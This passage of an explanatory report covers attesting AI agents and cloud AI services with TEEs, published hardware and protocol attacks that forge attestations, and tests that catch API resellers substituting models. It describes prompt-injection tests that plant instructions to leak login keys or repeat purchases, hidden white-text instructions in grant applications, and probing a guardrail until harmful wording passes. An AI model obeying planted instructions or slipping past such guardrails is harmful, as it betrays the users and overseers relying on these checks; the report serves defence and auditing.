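*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system that puts all of these into one report. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, with a protected GPU for the models. At first use, the owner's software attests the platform in roughly the steps described above, and the resulting report also contains a hash of the GPU's attestation. The owner then sends a request with a policy and a nonce. When the agent finishes, Omega returns a report that covers the request,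 the owner's policy, the model, the agent's built-in policy, the result and the nonce.

Measuring everything for the first request takes roughly 26 seconds, mostly because models are large. The platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output only about 0.2. Omega stores the first three measurements and reuses them, so later requests need only about 0.2 seconds of measuring.

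An owner can use the policy to limit what the agent does, for instance by allowing emails only to addresses on a list. Omega checks each tool call against the policy somewhere the agent can't reach, which took about 40 milliseconds per call. Bodea and colleagues tested this with five kinds of attack that planted instructions in the agent's context, such as to leak login keys or buy an item twice. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without policies and never with them.

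That result is less general than it looks because the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, while an owner would have to anticipate them. For an attack that raised the amount of a payment, the policy asked the user to confirm, so the attack's success rate of zero depends on the user noticing and refusing. The attacks also disrupted the agent's work even with the policies in place. The strongest model tested made the correct tool call 99% of the time normally, 71% with the planted text, and 81% with both the planted text and the policy.

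The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega machine that computed that result for that request. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works, and it covers the protocol's design, not the code. The tested prototype lacked two of the design's protections, the measured start-up and the hardware barrier that keeps agents away from the policy checker. The researchers estimated that the barrier would slow agents down by at most 0.03%, but they haven't shown that the barrier holds.

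On web tasks, Omega took 5 to 20% less time per step than running agents in separate confidential virtual machines. It was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, neither of which protects agents from the cloud provider. These figures exclude measurement time.

Omega's report covers the agent's side of a tool call. The design requires outside tools to be measured before an agent may rely on them, but the attack tests used mock tools. If an email company ran its service without a TEE, there would be nothing to measure, and the report would show only what the agent sent and the reply it got.

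### Proof-of-Guardrail and what not to trust from it

Companies often want to keep their agents' code and instructions secret, which rules out a full review of the source. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attests only the part that matters to the user, for example a guardrail, which is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls for harmful content or false statements.

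The developer puts the guardrail into a public wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. A TEE measures the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. For each reply, the hardware signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the report to confirm that the wrapper handled the reply, without learning anything about the agent.

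Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon both hosts the enclave and signs these reports, so the user has to trust it in both roles. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about five. Running inside the enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25 to 38% slower. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour because the guardrail and all its supporting software must fit in the enclave's memory. A small ordinary machine that could run the same agent cost about one cent an hour.

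The researchers changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100, and the agent's reply in 100. The user's check caught every change. Hashes and signatures should catch all such changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers assembled the system correctly.

The researchers warn against presenting the result as a proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tried, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also download the public guardrail and test wordings against it until a harmful one gets through. And the private agent isn't measured, so if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest restricting the private part to text instructions, which can't run commands by themselves.

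Their tests have another gap, because the enclave called language models, including Llama Guard, over the internet. The report showed that the wrapper was programmed to ask Llama Guard for a verdict, but the verdict came from an unattested machine. The wrapper can check that it has reached the right company's server, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust that company.

### Attaching an attestation to an agent's records

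An operator that swaps an agent's model or disables its safety filter can still produce validly signed records of the agent's actions. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such records to a logbook kept by an aircraft's own crew, and proposes adding the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder.

The proposal uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements as a computer starts and signs them on request. Whoever checks the record supplies a nonce. The TPM signs its measurements, including one for the model, together with a value computed from the nonce and the hash of the action's outcome. The checker gets separate results for whether the agent had permission to act and whether the machine was in the expected state. The most revealing result is an authorised action on a machine that was not in the expected state.

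Sokolov tried four cases. The checker accepted a normal record. When the model's measurement changed, the checker found that the signature was valid but the machine didn't match the reference values. It treated an old report as expired because the nonce was wrong, and it rejected a record whose outcome had been altered.

All this ran on a software TPM, with a made-up record and a short label in place of the model's hash. It shows that the components work together but gives no evidence about real hardware. A working version would have to hash the actual model, which many deployments don't do today. Even then, the attestation would link an outcome to a machine in a known state but wouldn't show that the outcome was correct.

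### What outsiders can check at Apple and Google

The largest deployments serve phones and other personal devices, not tool servers. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for the device. In its announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple noted that researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to log user data. To address this, the system uses a public log of software measurements, and devices send private requests only to servers whose measurements are in the log. Apple also publishes the compiled programs so researchers can examine what the measurements stand for, although compiled programs are much harder to read than source code.

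Apple makes the device, the server's chip and the software on both. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an accounting firm's audit of how Apple issues certificates to its servers, found the controls effective for the year to April 2026. The audit didn't cover the integrity of the AI services or physical security at the data centres that other companies run for Apple.

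In 2026, Apple began to run some requests on Google's cloud, on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have its software attested through at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key isn't enough to fake a server. Apple also keeps a log of every Google machine in the system, so a genuine chip that an attacker bought elsewhere would be excluded. This partly answers the objection from Trail of Bits, but Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

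Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, leaves more of the checking to Google. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an NCC Group assessment that Google commissioned, describes the process. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. A Google service holds the matching secret key and uses it only for servers that have a token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for running programs. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to carry out this check honestly.

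Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the assessment. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies user data. They considered some such power unavoidable, since the company that designs the chips could always build in a leak. They knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. The assessment did not cover the AMD-based platform that protects the front-end servers.

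The consultants also found weaknesses in the attestation code. One function was supposed to confirm that a connection belonged to an attested machine, but it reported success even when no attestation had succeeded. That situation shouldn't arise in normal use, but a fault elsewhere could cause it, so they advised Google to make the function fail in that case.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger with hashes of the server programs. Outsiders could still check little at launch, because Google had not yet opened the programs and attestation reports to outside experts, though it planned to.

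Apple and Google each write the software at both ends of the connection, so they can build these checks into the phone. The email company would have to publish its code and measurements and persuade the makers of many agents to check them.

### Bugs, bad inputs and outside services

Attested code can still have bugs, and because the hardware measures a program as it loads, an attacker who later exploits a bug can change what the running program does without changing the measurement. Settings, plug-ins and scripts that the program fetches after it starts can also change its behavior this way. If the email tool reads a list of blind-copy addresses from a settings file, a reviewer who saw only the code would find nothing suspicious. The reviewer also has to check what the program can load later and whether the program measures those files.

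The program may also receive bad inputs. If an attested currency converter gets last month's exchange rate, it will run as written but return the wrong total. For agents, the input may contain instructions. Bicakci discusses a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications, where an applicant could use white text to hide a request for top marks. In the proposed system, software cleans each application before the model reads it. The signed record contains hashes of the original and cleaned versions, so an auditor can see whether someone altered the application. The attestation can't show that the score was fair or that the cleaning caught every hidden instruction.

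A TEE protects memory, but the operator usually still controls the disk. Encryption stops the operator from reading or editing the stored data, but not from replacing it with an older copy. If the email tool keeps a list of invoices it has sent, restoring an old copy of that list could make the tool send Alice's invoice again. Omega guards against this by giving each stored entry a number from a counter that can't be turned back.

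Most tools also depend on outside services. Even if a reviewer has read every line of the email tool and the caller has verified its measurement, the tool still has to pass the invoice to an email provider. If the provider lost the message or copied it to a stranger, the attestation report would be the same.

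## How attestations have been forged or misdirected

Before sending the invoice to an attested email tool, the caller's software checks that a genuine chip signed the report, that the measurement matches the reviewed code, and that the report belongs to the connection it will use. Since September 2025, researchers have published several ways to pass these checks with a different program or machine. An attacker who did so could read the invoice, change it or copy it to a stranger, while the caller believed that only the reviewed code could read it.

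Some of these attacks require attaching a device to the server, while others require only control of the server's software or of the network between the caller and the server.

### A weakness in encrypted memory

Someone who taps the wires between the processor and a TEE's encrypted memory sees only scrambled data. Intel's and AMD's server processors compute each scrambled value from a secret key, the memory address and the data:

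*c* = E(*k*, *address*, *data*)

Nothing in this formula changes over time. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same *c* crosses the wires twice, and an eavesdropper can recognise the repetition. An old *c* still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that a value is stale.

Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected against both problems. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel gave up this protection when it raised the amount of memory a TEE could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Attackers can exploit the change with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

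### WireTap and TEE.fail: stolen signing keys

In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that records encrypted memory traffic without altering it. They targeted servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and Intel SGX, which protects single enclaves. The researchers used repeated values in the traffic to work out the key that signs the machine's attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. With a forged report, the researchers joined the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received the master secret that its members share.

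A month later, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to Intel TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They took the key from a machine that Intel's status check rated as fully up to date. They could then use any computer to sign a report containing any measurement they liked.

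In the invoice example, the email company could use an ordinary machine to run a version that copies every email, and sign a report containing the measurement of the clean version. A reviewer might have read every line of the clean version, but no TEE would be running it.

The stolen key also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. A GPU's protected mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains. With a forged report for the processor, Chuang and colleagues could present a GPU attestation from another computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running a language-model application without protection. A caller of such a service would wrongly think its prompts were hidden from the operator.

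Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's SEV-SNP. If an email tool kept its receipt-signing key in such a machine, an attacker could steal the key in the same way and sign receipts in the name of the company that runs the tool.

### Battering RAM and DDRop: stale data

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, appeared within days of WireTap. It used a device costing about $50 to interfere with memory addresses on DDR4 servers, so that the processor read data from the wrong place. The WireTap team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said that WireTap mainly breaks secrecy, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed the data. According to Keysight (2025), both attacks defeated attestation as well as secrecy. Battering RAM does not work on DDR5, which uses a different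 command format.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes another way to interfere with DDR5 memory. Its interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads the old value and treats it as current. The parts cost $159, excluding development and assembly. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. An attacker who already controls the host's software needs one short visit to install it and can carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

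On Intel TDX, researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. Checking for stolen keys would not detect this attack, because no key had leaked.

TDX has an optional mode with stronger memory checks. This mode would stop the attacker from tampering with other customers' machines, but the attacker could still forge their own machine's measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers read a victim's memory only in the default mode. DDRop also interferes with protected machines on AMD processors, but the researchers report forged attestations only on Intel's.

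### Mior and Skyfall: a malicious host

An operator can forge AMD reports without attaching anything to the memory. *Mior* (2026) describes an ETH Zurich team's attack on a server as it starts up. A security processor inside the chip fills in a table recording who owns each part of memory. The attack diverts some of that work, so the start-up seems to succeed but leaves important protections unset. The host can then copy a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the chip signs a report describing the harmless one.

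The attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. Whoever runs a server usually controls all of these, but a customer who rents a virtual machine on it does not. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the team could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tested one processor from AMD's Zen 5 generation and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable.

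Mior is one of a series of attacks. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the same table in a different way and forged attestation values. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) also forged reports, but Mior doesn't depend on the flaw it used, so fixing that flaw did not prevent Mior. *Staleus* (2026) let the host alter a virtual machine after it had passed attestation.

Skyfall, which became public in the same week of November 2026 as Mior, also affects SEV-SNP, but it leaks data rather than forging reports. It lets a malicious hypervisor recover values that a protected machine leaves in the processor. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had modified to pause while the key was within reach. They say a real attacker could get to the same point by stepping through the program. A caller deceived this way would still know which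 code ran, but would be mistaken about who could see the invoice.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A caller can also receive a true report from the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studied two ways of adding attestation to TLS, one from Intel and one from a draft internet standard. Both replaced the server's ordinary certificate with the attestation evidence, so the caller learned which code was running but not whose server it was on. An attacker who controlled the network could divert the connection to another machine running the same code.

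Diversion alone might do little harm, because the second machine would still run the reviewed email tool in a TEE. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion becomes dangerous when the second machine is somewhere an attacker can physically open and attack it.

In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the caller and the real email tool. The attacker passes on the caller's nonce, gets a fresh report from the real tool and presents it to the caller. The caller checks the report, finds nothing wrong and encrypts the invoice for the attacker's machine.

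*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven ways of tying a report to a connection during connection setup, using ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. None of them prevented relays, including one that combines the caller's nonce with the server's public key, as in the email example.

That result depends on what the attacker can steal. To relay a report that names the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching secret key, which should never leave the TEE. The researchers' model allows for a leak of that key, and they point out that a faulty random number generator could also make it predictable. *TEE Anchor*, by contrast, treats ties to the server's certificate as robust and ties to a nonce alone as weak. The two accounts probably differ because they make different assumptions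 about leaks. Since attacks like Skyfall can extract keys from protected machines, a cautious caller should not assume that the connection's key is safe.

The researchers recommend attesting after the encrypted connection exists. The TEE can then put a value derived from the connection's shared secret into the report. An attacker in the middle shares one secret with the caller and another with the email tool, so the value in a relayed report would not match the caller's.

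An affected vendor announced the flaw in late February 2026. A public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, followed in March for Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data. The flaw also affected products from Privasys and Edgeless Systems and an implementation by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also lists Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, as affected.

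The consortium's code was archived on 22 July, and the draft standard was withdrawn the next day. On 4 September, Privasys switched to performing attestation after connection set-up. In their September revision, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

They also compare the severity score of the flaw they report, 7.5 out of 10, with Fabricked's 5.9, and conclude that attested connections are among the weakest points in the field. But the comparison leaves out two of the strongest hardware attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, which have no scores because the chip makers don't promise protection against them.

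| Attack | Made public | Hardware | Access needed | Effect on attestation | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | A stolen key can sign any report | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Altered memory can defeat the check | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical, plus the host's software | A stolen Intel key can sign any report and help pass Nvidia's check | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
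| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | One short visit, plus the host's software | A valid Intel TDX report contains a false measurement | Researchers told both makers in advance; both exclude physical attacks |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | A valid AMD report contains a false measurement | Firmware dated August; a further update planned for December |
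| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | No forgery shown; data leak | Microcode dated August; a further update planned for November |
| Relay attacks | February 2026 | Any TEE behind the affected connection software | The network path and, in some designs, a leaked key | A genuine report describes another machine | Privasys changed its design; others archived or withdrew theirs |

### The dispute over physical attacks

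Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day the attack was disclosed, repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. Both companies expect server TEEs to sit in data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the hardware.

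The researchers reply that the chip makers sell this technology as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access as ways to reach the hardware. In an Ars Technica article that Wombatech (2025) reproduces, the security researcher HD Moore complains that customers of confidential computing have trouble knowing what they are buying. The article adds that none of the chip makers prominently displays the exclusion of physical attacks.

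How much the exclusion matters to a caller depends on who owns the server. If the email company rents a virtual machine in a large data centre, its staff can't attach an interposer, so attestation still limits what they can do. If the company keeps the server in its own office, the caller is checking a company that has physical access to the hardware, so attestation gives little protection against a determined operator.

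This dispute doesn't arise with Mior. The team says "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI" (the BIOS), so the attack falls within what SEV-SNP is supposed to resist, and AMD has issued firmware for it. AMD sometimes also fixes flaws it hasn't promised to protect against. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD describes an attack as physical and out of scope but supplies updates anyway.

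### What patches and revocation can restore

A patch for Mior or Fabricked helps a caller only if the caller's software insists on it. AMD makes this possible by deriving each chip's signing key from a secret inside the chip and the firmware version:

*signing key* = F(*chip secret*, *firmware version*)

A server with old firmware can't produce the key for the new version, so it can't pass as updated. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the advisory for Fabricked, lists the lowest version that a report should show for each processor family. Verifiers that don't raise their minimum will keep accepting reports from vulnerable servers. Updates can also take time to arrive, because AMD gives platform firmware to server makers, who then supply the BIOS update to customers.

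A chip's attestations can be forged if the secret from which its signing keys are derived leaks. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. Anyone who has it can compute the chip's signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has yet to release. No update can make that chip's reports trustworthy again, so callers have to reject the chip itself.

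Patches can't fix the weakness in memory encryption that WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop exploit. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine through a microcode update, so current servers will have the weakness for as long as they are in use.

A chip maker can revoke a chip's attestation key once it learns that someone has copied it, and verifiers will then refuse new reports signed with that key. But TEE.fail worked on a machine that verifiers still trusted. Revocation also doesn't reveal which earlier reports were false, so an owner who relied on one may never know whether the invoice was private.

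### Why custody matters again

The Ritual essay distinguishes what a report proves about software from who has custody of the machine. A standard TDX report from a server at OVH, a hosting company, looks the same as one from a server in an attacker's garage. The WireTap paper advised networks to stop accepting unknown parties as trusted members based on attestation alone. According to the essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already screened its members or started to.

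Some cloud companies already vouch for their machines. Amazon signs the attestations of its Nitro enclaves, and Microsoft's cloud adds a signature showing that a machine runs there. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no such signature when the essay appeared, although its Confidential Space service issued signed tokens.

Other schemes could extend this to smaller companies. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a hosting company would sign a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier. A factory reset would give the processor a new identifier and invalidate old endorsements. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. In Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a given machine. The scheme was operating on a small scale and would be hard to expand because processors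 are checked one by one.

*TEE Anchor* has an organisation vouch for its machines in a similar way. It argues that one such check can counter physical attacks, diversion and relays, provided nobody can carry out a physical attack on the organisation's premises. A caller can also keep a list of approved processors, as Apple does for the Google machines in its system.

Proof of location doesn't fix weaknesses in the chip, so someone who extracts a key from an approved server can still forge that server's reports anywhere until the maker or the organisation revokes its approval. It also can't protect the caller from the organisation that supplies the proof. A government can compel a data centre to cooperate and forbid it to tell customers. In a passage the essay quotes, Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google, argues that the technology's real purpose is to make disclosing customers'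 data too expensive. A provider that secretly stole the data would risk losing its whole business if one whistleblower came forward.

That argument is fairly strong for a large cloud company with many customers to lose. It doesn't apply to an anonymous host, which can attack its own server without witnesses. If such a host offers an attested email tool, the attestation report is little better as evidence than the host's own promise to run the right code.

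## Testing and re-running a hosted model's work

Suppose the firm from the invoice example pays an outside agent to read its suppliers' bills and list the amounts due. The agent's operator advertises a large language model but could run a smaller one and keep the savings. Most of the replies would look the same. Attestation can show which model a machine loaded, if the operator offers it and nobody has forged the report. A caller without attestation can still test the model's answers, or repeat some of the work and compare the results.

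A substitute can differ from the advertised model a lot or very little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists substitutes such as smaller models from the same family, models from other families, versions with extra training, and quantised versions. Quantisation stores each of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster.

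An honest operator may still send requests to another model when the advertised one is overloaded, or run faulty software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. For weeks, the bug kept a model from choosing its most likely words, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Comparing answers with a reference

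The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave their family and developer but got their size or quantisation right less than 5% of the time. An operator can also secretly instruct the model to give another name.

Better tests compare the service's replies with those of a reference, a copy of the advertised model that the tester trusts. Cai and colleagues tried several of these tests on quantised models, with poor results. In one, they trained classifiers to tell two models' writing apart. Classifiers in earlier work had reached about 98% accuracy on unrelated models, but accuracy was only 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from its own 8-bit version.

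Exam scores also did little to distinguish a model from its 8-bit version. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version did slightly better than the original. An operator can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Model equality testing compares whole collections of replies. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the reference, then measures how similar the replies are within each collection and between the two:

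difference = (similarity within A) + (similarity within B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

Two replies count as similar if they have the same tokens (words or parts of words) in the same positions. To check whether the difference between the two collections of replies could be due to chance, the program shuffles all the replies into two random collections, recomputes the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a mismatch.

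On smaller models, this test detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger ones, but when the researchers mixed the replies so that only 20% came from the quantised model, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest operator. A dishonest operator could therefore substitute a fifth of its replies with little risk of being caught by this test.

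Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. These reveal much smaller changes than the text does, although they also vary a little between machines running the same model. The operator decides whether to return them, and four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not.

### A test based on ranks

Repeating a prompt many times is expensive and may alert the operator. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once:

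1. The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations and gets one reply to each from the service.
2. The reference model answers each prompt 100 times on the tester's own machine.
3. The reference model scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are. At each position it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply.
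4. The tester works out where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores for that prompt.

The position is a number from 0 to 1:

*r* = (lower scores + *U* × equal scores) / 100

Here *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the reference model, its reply is one more random draw from that model, so *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. If it runs a different model, the values of *r* tend to bunch together, for example near 1 if the reference model often gives the replies' wording a low probability. A standard statistical test measures how unevenly the 100 values are spread.

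The table compares this with model equality testing, with a limit of 100 calls each to the service. Each figure is the detection rate averaged over all possible mixtures, from no substituted replies to all of them. Both tests wrongly flag honest operators about 5% of the time, so a figure near 5% means the test detected nothing.

| Substitute | Rank test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
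| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Both tests did much better when the operator had secretly added instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test then averaged above 85% for every instruction tried.

Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. Two companies' versions of Llama failed the rank test in 96% and 99% of trials. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time, which might have led a tester to accuse the company of swapping models. The rate was that high only because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

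The rank test needs a local copy of the model, so it can't check models whose developers keep the weights secret. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried it against an operator who knows how the test works.

Tests published in 2026 address some of these problems. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It needs only the developer's official service for comparison, so it also works on closed models. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved an operator money and raised no alarm on 16 genuine services. It also flagged 7 of 28 live reseller endpoints (each the address where a service offers one model).

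*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for model substitution that affects only a tenth of the traffic, whereas model equality testing failed when substitution affected a fifth. The test needed a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and raised no false alarms on the 26 honest endpoints in its trial.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish a swapped model from changed settings. Its test raised an alarm 78% of the time when all the replies came from a substitute model, and 8% of the time when the model was the same but the operator had slightly changed the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens. However, changing how much the same model reasoned before answering set off the alarm 61% of the time. This isn't model substitution, though a caller who paid for thorough reasoning may still want to know about it.

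### An audit of 24 reseller endpoints

Resellers offer well-known models to people whose country or budget rules out the official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers that don't disclose where they send requests, and found them in the code behind 187 research papers. Fifteen of these resellers were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H.

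The table shows the closest match that LLMmap, a fingerprinting program, found for each of the 24 endpoints. LLMmap asks a set of chosen questions and measures how far the answers are from those of known models. "Distant" means that the right model was closest, but the endpoint's answers were over 25% farther from that model's fingerprint than the official service's answers were.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
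|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Distant | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Distant | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

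Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model and three more (12.50%) were distant. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap's error rate on six endpoints they set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven. However, the six endpoints covered only three kinds of substitution, which the researchers had modelled on the audit's own results.

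Some of the matches are hard to explain as fraud. An operator saves nothing by selling GPT-5-mini and serving the larger GPT-5. The endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics contest, though a model of that size should have done much worse. LLMmap may have correctly detected that these endpoints weren't running GPT-5 as advertised but misidentified the model they were running.

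Zhang and colleagues warn that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the model but doesn't prove it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the closest match on all three services, but accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% on each, compared with 83.8% on the official service. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. They found no link between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, though with 24 endpoints they could have detected only a strong one. They don't extend the test results to the other 14 services.

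### Moonshot's checks on tool calls

A small drop in a model's quality can matter more to an agent than to a person reading the reply, because a tool may reject a request with one badly formed field. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can host them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot says that Kimi K2's performance varied between these companies and that customers had no easy way to check it.

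Moonshot therefore released a test that anyone can run. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends Moonshot's own prompts to a host and compares the results with those from the official service. It checks whether the model called a tool and what the call contained. The official service responded with a tool call to 1,286 of 4,000 prompts, and every call fitted the tool's input template. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts' tool-calling behaviour was only 61 to 72% similar to the reference.

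Such a score doesn't show why a host falls short. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to reproduce Moonshot's official scores for Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and at first got very different results. The engineer had no reason to cheat, but customers of a company using the same set-up would still have received faulty tool calls.

Moonshot has since added other tests, listed in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. One uses long mathematics problems to expose quantisation damage and memory faults that short tests miss. Hosts can run the tests before a new model's release, and Moonshot plans a public leaderboard. This should help honest hosts fix mistakes, but a dishonest host could recognise the published prompts and give them special treatment.

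### Why honest re-runs differ

A caller who has the model's weights can run the same request and compare the replies word for word. Replies from an honest service often differ too, so a mismatch is not conclusive. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with the models set to choose the most likely token every time. None of the replies exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

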